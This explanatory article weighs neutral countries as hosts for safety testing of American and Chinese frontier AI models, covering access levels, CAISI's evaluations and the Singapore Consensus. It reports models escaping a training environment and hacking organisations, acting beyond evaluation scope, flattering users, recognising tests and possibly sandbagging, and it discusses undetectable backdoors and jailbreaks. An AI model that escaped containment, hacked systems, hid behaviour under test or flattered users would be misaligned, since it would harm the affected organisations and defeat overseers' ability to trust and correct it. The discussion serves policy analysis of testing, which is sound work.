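# Singapore, Switzerland and other neutral countries as hosts for testing American and Chinese AI models

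## What would testing American and Chinese models in a third country involve?

Third-country testing is a proposal for checking the safety of the world's most advanced AI models. A country outside the rivalry between the United States and China, such as Singapore or Switzerland, would host tests of American and Chinese models, in the hope that both governments would believe the results. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced such a test, though state bodies and companies in both countries already test models at home.

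The tests would cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as examples, and reports a common view that China is slightly behind at the cutting edge. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Inspecting a model is therefore more awkward than inspecting a missile, because an inspector who copies the weights leaves with the model itself.

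### What a test measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers usually assess capability, behaviour or safeguards, and each requires different evidence.

In a capability test, the testers set a task and count successes. They might ask the model to find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it, or to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A team that gives the model a command line and a hundred attempts will usually record a higher score than a team that asks once. Only a success settles whether the model can do the task, because a model that fails might succeed with different testers. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore disagree about whether a low score reflects the model's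 limits or weak elicitation.

Behaviour here means what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* collects examples from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have since acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. A capability score could have shown that these models were able to break into computers, but it could not have shown that they would do so.

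Testing must also measure how often a model misbehaves, which takes many trials. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of the situations that a test samples, the chance that *n* independent trials show no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A thousand trials without misbehaviour therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 0.3%. A model that handles a million tasks a day and misbehaves at that rate would do so on 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in use, but models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested.

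Testing safeguards means trying to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that the developer has added to stop misuse. The result applies to the configuration tested and can go out of date when the developer changes a filter. It is least informative for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain the model to stop refusing.

### What the host would do

A host could lend a room, run a secure facility, or do the tests itself.

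Switzerland has already served as a meeting place for American and Chinese officials, who held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A host in this role needs no computers or technical staff. It could bring the two sides' scientists together to agree on test methods. Each side would then test its own models at home and would have to trust the results the other reported.

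As a test site, the host would supply a guarded building, computers and an isolated network, and visiting experts would run the tests. No country has announced such a site for American and Chinese frontier models. The nearest precedent is the "transparency centre" that Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened in Zurich in 2018 so that governments and business partners could examine its source code. Kaspersky ran the centre, and Switzerland supplied little more than the location. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. Its main worry was the Russian government's hold over the company, which examining source code could not have resolved. After the incidents of 2026, the host of an AI test site would also have to be confident that a model under test could not get out of the building's network, which was not a concern at Kaspersky's centre.

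As an independent tester, the host would choose the tests, run them with its own staff and take responsibility for the findings. Britain's state-backed AI safety institute has done this for American companies. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Britain is too close an American ally for China to consider it neutral, but the example shows that developers will let a foreign government test an unreleased model. Singapore, which has its own testing bodies, could aim for this role. The role is the most demanding one, since a tester that is poor at drawing out a model's capabilities will produce reassuring results whether or not the model is safe.

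### How much of the model the tester can reach

What any of these arrangements could find out depends on the access level.

Public use gives the tester the same access as a paying customer, through an app or a programming interface, with the model's safeguards in place. This is enough to see how the finished product behaves and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards. It is a poor guide to dangerous capability, because if the model refuses a question about growing a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered without its safeguards. The developer can also read the questions and change the model from one day to the next, and could in principle serve the tester a different model from the one customers use.

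Deeper use means the developer gives chosen testers a version without refusals or filters, and sometimes shows them more of the model's reasoning. Testers can then run the same tasks with and without safeguards to see what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards prevent. But the model still runs on the developer's machines, so testers have to trust that it is the one the developer will release, and the developer may see test questions that a government would rather keep secret.

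Querying also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of querying will find. Their proof concerns classifiers, which are much simpler than frontier models, but larger and more complicated models are probably no easier to check for such triggers.

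A tester who holds the weights can run the model on its own machines, where the developer can't watch the tests or substitute another version. It can also retrain the model to see what a thief or a determined misuser could get out of it, and study the model's internal activity. This access reveals more than any other, but it doesn't include the training data or the developer's plans for using the model, and researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, in some simple kinds of network, a trigger can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights. A tester with the weights can also copy the model.

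Some of this testing requires nobody's cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had downloaded the weights and run them on its own servers. When testers used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A laboratory in Singapore or Zurich could repeat the exercise without asking Beijing or DeepSeek. Chinese models are already widely used abroad. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September.

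Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed. So without anyone's permission, a host can get the deepest level of access to many Chinese models, but only the shallowest level to most of the important American ones.

Outsiders can test unreleased American or Chinese models only if the developer agrees, and a trusted test would add the most for these models. The OpenAI models that broke out in July did so from a training environment, which outsiders can't examine through a customer account. A test before release can also change the decision to release, but once a model's weights are published it is too late, since nobody can recall the copies.

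### Who tests models at home

A host would need counterparts in both countries, and the two systems do not match.

The American counterpart would be CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department gave it its present name and mandate in June 2025. CAISI tests models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and also assesses foreign models. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and no federal AI statute gives it the power to demand a model or block a release. However, the German Marshall Fund describes the Trump administration's pre-release review as strident and only nominally voluntary.

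China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, presents itself abroad as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a laboratory, and it has no regulatory power. Two of its members do much of the relevant technical work:

- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research academy under the industry ministry. It runs safety benchmarks, helps to draft standards and organises voluntary commitments by companies.
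- Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research laboratory that builds models of its own. It also publishes evaluations of frontier risks, including cyberattacks and biological misuse.

Neither body can license or forbid a model. That power belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion. The technical standard for that assessment called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, largely about prohibited content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. A host would probably have to deal with both the regulator and the Chinese bodies that know most about frontier risks, because those bodies have no authority over releases and the regulator has mostly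 tested for other things.

### Where official contact stands

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but there is no public record of them discussing tests of each other's models. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. On September 20, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had been set up. Bessent also said Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

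Both governments confirmed the outline at the end of Xi's state visit that week. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. It also sets up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two items in nearly the same words. Neither passage mentions testing or a third country.

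The channel is still limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Yang writes that, by several accounts, it amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik carried remarks in which Bessent still described the channel as under construction (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

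A channel of this kind requires much less of the two governments than a shared test would, because they would use it to report problems after they occur, without handing over any models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the two sides to admit shared vulnerabilities, but not to establish strategic trust first. Sun also wants them to agree on how to classify incidents. That could be a modest step towards testing, because agreeing on which incidents are serious would help them agree on what to test for.

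The next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, added little detail. The two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. None of these reported outcomes includes testing, though the "guardrails" might eventually include it.

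The two governments also differ on what form any cooperation should take. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the Washington summit's results came out, the Chinese foreign ministry called for the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN-run test site would suit Beijing, but Washington would probably reject it. Washington seems more likely to accept a narrow technical arrangement between the two governments and one host, and Beijing has at least said that it is willing to keep talking bilaterally. The governments do not own the models, so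 a test of unreleased ones could not go ahead without the companies that hold the weights, though Lim and Kok point out that the private sector has no part in the proposed alert system.

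## Why use a third country instead of testing each other's models directly?

The United States and China can begin testing without a host. Each can test its own companies' models and the other's public models, and the two could in principle test models jointly, as Britain and the United States already do. A host is worth involving only if it provides something these simpler arrangements cannot.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | What it exposes | Why the other side might reject the result |
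|---|---|---|---|
| Each country tests only its own models | Potentially the most, if developers open their weights and records to their own government | Nothing to the rival | The rival can't check the tests, or know whether bad results went unpublished |
| Each tests the other's public models alone | Whatever published weights or a customer account allow, and nothing about unreleased models | Little beyond the tests that the tester publishes | The tester wants its own side to come out ahead |
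| The two test together | As much as both agree to open | Test questions, elicitation methods and perhaps weights, directly to the rival | Either side can suspect the other of holding back its best tests or models |
| A third country hosts or does the testing | As much as the developers will open to the host | The same material to the host, and to the rival if security fails | The host may seem unskilled, insecure or partial |

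### Each country tests its own models

A government can test its own companies' models most thoroughly, because it can ask for material that no company would show a rival. The United States and China both do some domestic testing already. In July 2026, Chinese authorities were building a state-led safety benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and made-up answers, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. But a foreign government sees only the results that the testing country chooses to release.

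Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the two countries should build on home testing anyway. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel". He argues that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so each government will make the most important decisions at home, out of self-interest. Each can still conclude that safety work is essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Nobody yet knows how to keep models safe as they grow more powerful, so Sheehan thinks getting better at this matters far more than agreeing to do the same things.

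Contact between the two sides would still be useful. They could share methods of testing whether a model can devise a new pathogen or evade human control. Sheehan admits that this is delicate, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. But if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Contact would also give each side some idea of the other's precautions. Leaders who know nothing about their rival's precautions will assume the worst, which intensifies the race.

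American officials can't simply trust that China is testing for a given risk, but Sheehan thinks a dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about it. Sheehan would also keep safety out of any bargain over American chip exports, because a government that does safety work only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

Sheehan's argument counts against third-country hosts, although Sheehan does not discuss them. If both governments test seriously for their own reasons, and talk enough for each to see that the other does, a shared facility adds little.

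The argument is weakest where the harm falls abroad. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and has published its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the test was not disinterested. But if they are right, criminals anywhere can use the model against foreign companies, and China will suffer only part of the harm. Dialogue also provides limited evidence, because an American official might leave convinced that Chinese testers understand cyberattacks and still not know how the next Chinese model had scored. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough and presents it as a starting point.

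### One country tests the other's public models

CAISI has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, which show how much one country can learn about a rival's models without its help. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, also pointed to weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

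A reader in Beijing could reasonably have dismissed the evaluation as advertising because of how the findings were presented. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Alongside the security findings, the evaluation reported how often each model repeated misleading Communist Party narratives.

Later evaluations were drier, and their findings less one-sided. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. CAISI also tested the model in both Chinese and English, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

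The most contested number is how far China is behind. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI compared models using a method from school exam design. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(*θ* − *δ*), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of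 the time.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI ran the weights itself and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public science test, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain why the two disagree. The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On that science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

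CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, not by their results. PortBench is unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but DeepSeek can't check whether the test is fair either. Any evaluator with a stake in the outcome will have this problem when it uses private questions.

In other respects CAISI took some care to be fair. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used the developer's recommended settings and mathematics prompt, without which the scores fell by 5–10%. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The V4 Pro report found DeepSeek's model cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

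Britain joined the United States for the next test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due to be released. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. Hosting constraints limited the testers to a selection of cyber tests, and they called the results preliminary. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

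The testers also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One user with experience of Chinese models in security work objected online that Kimi K3 uses many tokens and had probably hit the cap before reaching its best performance. This is another example of the elicitation problem, which is hard to settle when the other side sets the cap. Lutnick again presented the result as evidence of American leadership.

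Chinese accounts describe the gap very differently. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. That need not contradict CAISI, since models can score within a few points of each other on an easy test and still be months apart on harder ones, but it means each government can choose the number that suits it.

Some Chinese commentators also doubt the motive behind American security assessments. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The translation's preface describes the report's "security threats" as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. The think tank estimated China's lag at 3 to 12 months, which is compatible with CAISI's estimate. The preface is not about CAISI, but an assessment from the American government would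 probably meet at least as much suspicion.

CAISI's own mandate gives Beijing an obvious reason to doubt its measurements, even though they could still be accurate. NIST, the standards agency in charge of the centre, has since renamed it, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

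Americans may be no more willing to accept a favorable test result for a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently. On that view, a clean result would not settle the matter, whether it came from CAISI or Singapore.

China has less access to American models if it wants to test them in return. Its testers can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, one of the models in CAISI's first comparison, but not GPT-5 or any of its successors.

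### The two test together

Joint testing would remove much of the suspicion about who chose the questions, but it would also expose more to the rival than any other arrangement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation on each of four kinds of technical work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, leak sensitive information, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

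Bucknall and colleagues judged two kinds of work easier for rivals to share. One is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim a party has made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The other is writing common protocols, for instance on what counts as an AI incident, because these mostly set down what both sides already know. They judged shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but did not conclude that rivals should avoid them.

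Joint evaluations carry several risks. A good method for eliciting a model's abilities can also be used to improve the model. For example, asking models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tests, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A precise measure of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a target. Testing for cyberattack abilities can require information that governments keep secret, and a joint exercise may give each side privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, which it could use to tamper with them.

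The risk varies with the subject, however. Bucknall and colleagues see much less danger in jointly testing for false or biased answers, studying what makes an evaluation reliable, or sharing the software that runs the tests. Some of that software is already shared. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 with Inspect, a tool built by Britain's AI institute.

The United States and China have some common ground on AI risk. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know how a system works. They collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that supplied many of the American passages, so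 the overlap may be smaller now. The two governments could also agree that systems should be reliable but disagree about which failures are serious.

The two papers suggest that the subjects easiest to test jointly differ from those that most worry national security officials. Britain and the United States could test Kimi K3's hacking ability together because they are allies. Washington and Beijing could meet in a third country to work on low-risk subjects, such as protocols and verification, without anyone handing over a model.

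### What a host could add

A third-country host's main advantage is that it has less stake in whether American or Chinese models lead. When CAISI puts DeepSeek eight months behind, a sceptic in Beijing can cite the agency's mandate as a reason to doubt the result. That objection would be much weaker if Singapore ran comparable tests on the same weights and also found an eight-month gap, whereas Washington would have to explain the difference if Singapore found a gap of only three months.

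Testing in a neutral country is also easier to defend politically. An American official who sent an unreleased model to a Chinese laboratory would have to explain the decision to Congress, and a Chinese official would face similar trouble at home. Sending the models to a third country would let each government take part without appearing to submit to the other's inspectors.

A host could also test both countries' models under the same conditions, including tasks, token limits and treatment of safeguards. CAISI already controls many of these conditions in its own tests, so a host isn't strictly necessary for consistency, but CAISI's tests let one rival choose the conditions for both. Small choices can change the scores, which would give two rival agencies plenty to argue about. For example, CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public test of attack-writing, was 21.4% in its July 8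 report and 24% in its joint report with Britain two weeks later.

### The case against a host

Using a host country adds another route for leaks, because its staff, machines and networks must be protected as well as those of the two rivals. It is safer than direct exchange only if the host can keep each rival away from the other's material. Developers would have to trust the host's methods for protecting model weights and test questions.

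A neutral host may also lack the skill to test the models well. The American and British institutes are among the most experienced testers in the world, yet they had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A less experienced host would probably do worse, and the United States and China might both dismiss its results.

For open-weight models, a host may also be unnecessary, since other countries already test them without a special arrangement. UK AISI has run its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3 on October 30 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Both countries are American allies, so their findings may not persuade Beijing, but they show that CAISI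 is not alone in worrying about these models. A host would be more useful for testing unreleased models and closed American ones, but developers will be least willing to hand those over.

Countries may find it harder to stay neutral. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework. If Washington went ahead, Beijing would have trouble accepting as neutral a country that agreed, and a country that refused might lose its chance to test American models.

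## What did the Singapore Consensus settle, and what did it leave open?

In 2025, Singapore brought together scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, to draw up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. They revised it in 2026. Many of the priorities concern testing. The contributors agreed on a good deal about what tests can and can't show, but they set no pass marks, chose no testing body and kept policy out of scope.

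### How the reports came about

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in Singapore on April 26, 2025. An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft. Three of its members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Canadian research institute Mila, and one at a university in Singapore.

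The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and on existing research agendas, all from American or British institutions such as Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST and Britain's AI institute. The committee sent its draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Two officials from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind much of Singapore's AI testing policy, helped coordinate the writing.

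The scientists met again on May 18 and 19, 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the agency's reasons for an update, including the expected spread of AI agents and a rise in scams, cyberattacks and AI-generated sexual content. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the new version in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Chinese organisations had a larger part in producing the 2026 text than the 2025 one, though the procedure was much the same. The 2026 steering committee had 14 members: five from Chinese organisations, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. In 2025, none of the five writing coordinators came from a Chinese organisation. In 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, supplied one of the three lead writers and shared the secretariat with IMDA and the Future of Life Institute, an American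 non-profit. A critic in Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the 2026 text as a Western draft that Chinese scientists merely commented on.

### What the reports cover

The 2025 report sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Together they provide defence in depth, in which a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses.

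In 2026 the Singapore Consensus added a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a short subsection in the section on control. It covers preparing for the failures and misuse that work in the other areas doesn't prevent, for instance by patching critical infrastructure faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues made the change because they think the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. On this view, even a well-run test before release could only be one safeguard among several.

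The 2026 report also has a companion on AI agents. It sets out ten principles, grouped by stage:

- **Design and development.** Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Traceable identity means being able to tell which agent acted, and on whose authority. Auditability means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct what it did.
- **Testing and deployment.** Validated deployment means releasing an agent only after tests suited to its autonomy and setting. Adversarial resilience is its ability to withstand attack, and multi-agent stability means that errors don't cascade from one agent to another.
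- **Operation.** Runtime assurance means detecting and containing an agent that drifts outside its limits. Interruptibility means that people can stop it, legibility that they can follow its reasoning, and human oversight that they review its most consequential actions.

The paper lists guidance from several governments for each principle. On least privilege, Singapore's IMDA and China's industry ministry give much the same advice, and NIST and CAISI have suggested grading how far to trust an agent with its tools. On validated deployment, a Chinese standards committee bases its safety classes on how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used. NIST's risk framework calls for a review of risk and capability thresholds before a decision to deploy.

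This is arguably better evidence of common ground between governments than anything in the main report, because officials on each side wrote the guidance for their own purposes. But much of it is voluntary, and it deals mainly with managing agents day to day. It doesn't show that the two governments would agree on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues call the companion's findings exploratory.

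### Areas of mutual interest

Both reports use the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for safety work that competitors could reasonably share. The standard example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. An accident harms public trust in flying, so each company benefits if the other avoids one, and knowing why an aircraft crashed does little to help either company outsell the other.

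The definition changed between the two reports. Song and colleagues meant research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. Bengio and colleagues mean research and information that people can collaborate on with little risk. The newer definition is easier to meet, because a company may have little to lose by sharing something and still have no reason to share it.

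The 2026 examples include risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, common protocols for agents, and chip features that could prove what a computer is running without exposing the model. Incident reporting fits the aviation comparison best, but still imperfectly, because aircraft makers work under regulators who certify their products and can ground them. A detailed account of how a model broke into a company's network could also help someone repeat the attack, whereas a crash report doesn't usually help anyone build a weapon.

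Both reports are also more optimistic about shared testing than the research they cite. They refer to Bucknall and colleagues when they list verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas for cooperation, but they don't mention that Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations harder for rivals to share than the other two.

In 2025 Song and colleagues warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, even if a country wanted to tell others that a new system posed a global risk of criminal misuse. The corresponding passage in 2026 omits this warning and calls better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest. A host would still face the problem, because it would need strong elicitation methods to produce a credible result and would then hold material that neither side wanted the other to have.

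### Thresholds and scores

A risk threshold is a measured level of danger at which a developer or government should act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Both documents give risk thresholds as their first example of mutual interest, and Bengio and colleagues list agreed thresholds among the needs common to every policy area they cover. But they set none, and offer only the illustration that a system able to give attackers substantial help with cyberattacks might pose an unacceptable risk.

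Somebody would still have to decide what counts as substantial. When Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. That result would meet a threshold of "any success" but not one of "half of attempts". Ten attempts are too few to tell whether it would meet a threshold of 20%, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Two governments would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the token limit as well as the cut-off.

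It is worth trying to get two rival governments to agree on thresholds, because a company would find those harder to move than its own. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed the old thresholds.

In 2025 Song and colleagues named three common weaknesses of benchmarks and audits. A test may measure skill at taking tests instead of the ability itself, or its results may not carry over to real use. It may also fail to capture an abstract quality such as deceptiveness, even when testers run it carefully. Song and colleagues also found that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

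The 2026 report also recommends that anyone reporting an evaluation state the version of the system, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. A host could adopt this recommendation immediately. Evaluation reports in this form wouldn't have settled the dispute between CAISI and DeepSeek over V4 Pro, but readers could have seen more easily where the two differed.

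Both documents also acknowledge that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. For example, the 2026 report cites a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. OpenAI's own evaluations reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive tendency to flatter users in April 2025. Any host country that followed the Consensus could report what a model had done under stated conditions, but it couldn't certify the model as safe.

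### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and to behave differently as a result. Song and colleagues mentioned the problem only in passing in 2025, but by 2026 it had become one of the main concerns about testing. Bengio and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

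A model that recognises a test might hide bad behaviour, or "sandbag" by deliberately scoring below its real ability. Bengio and colleagues suggest removing the cues that give a test away, making tests harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour while the tests run. They also want secure access that would let outsiders detect and neutralise a model's awareness that it is being tested. An ordinary customer account wouldn't be enough for that, which gives a host a scientific reason to ask for deeper access.

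These remedies are hard to apply at a secure test site. A host would want to cut the building off from the internet, so that a model couldn't escape and nobody could steal it. But a model told to do ordinary office work on a network with no outside traffic has a strong hint that the work isn't real. The host could simulate the internet, but this would take a lot of engineering, and an unconvincing simulation would also be a clue.

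### Secure access for outside testers

Section 1.5 of the 2026 report, about a page on secure evaluation infrastructure, comes closest to describing a test site. Bengio and colleagues write that academics now firmly agree that outsiders can examine a model better when they have deeper access to it and to the company behind it, and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible.

In 2025 Song and colleagues said that the infrastructure should ideally allow double-blind testing, in which the evaluator can't reach the weights directly and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. This would protect the model from theft and keep the developer from preparing for the tests. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues said only that such testing could ideally be possible. The change may be only editorial, but the 2026 report also acknowledges a gap between the secure infrastructure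 that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

Three questions remain open in both years: which evaluations need which level of access, how to build efficient infrastructure, and how to use the results in decisions about risk. A host would need answers to all three. The last is partly political, because the results have no effect unless a developer or regulator has agreed to act on them.

The section also addresses a simpler situation than a host would face. It treats testing mainly as an arrangement between a company that wants to protect its intellectual property and an outside auditor that wants an honest test. It also mentions certification, purchasing decisions and public trust. If Singapore tested an American model for China's benefit as well as America's, Washington would also worry about what Beijing could learn through the host, and both governments might wonder what Singapore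 would keep. Hiding the weights from the tester would help, but both governments would still have to trust whoever operated the machines holding the weights.

### Who took part

The contributor lists show how far the process reached into the organisations that a real test would need.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
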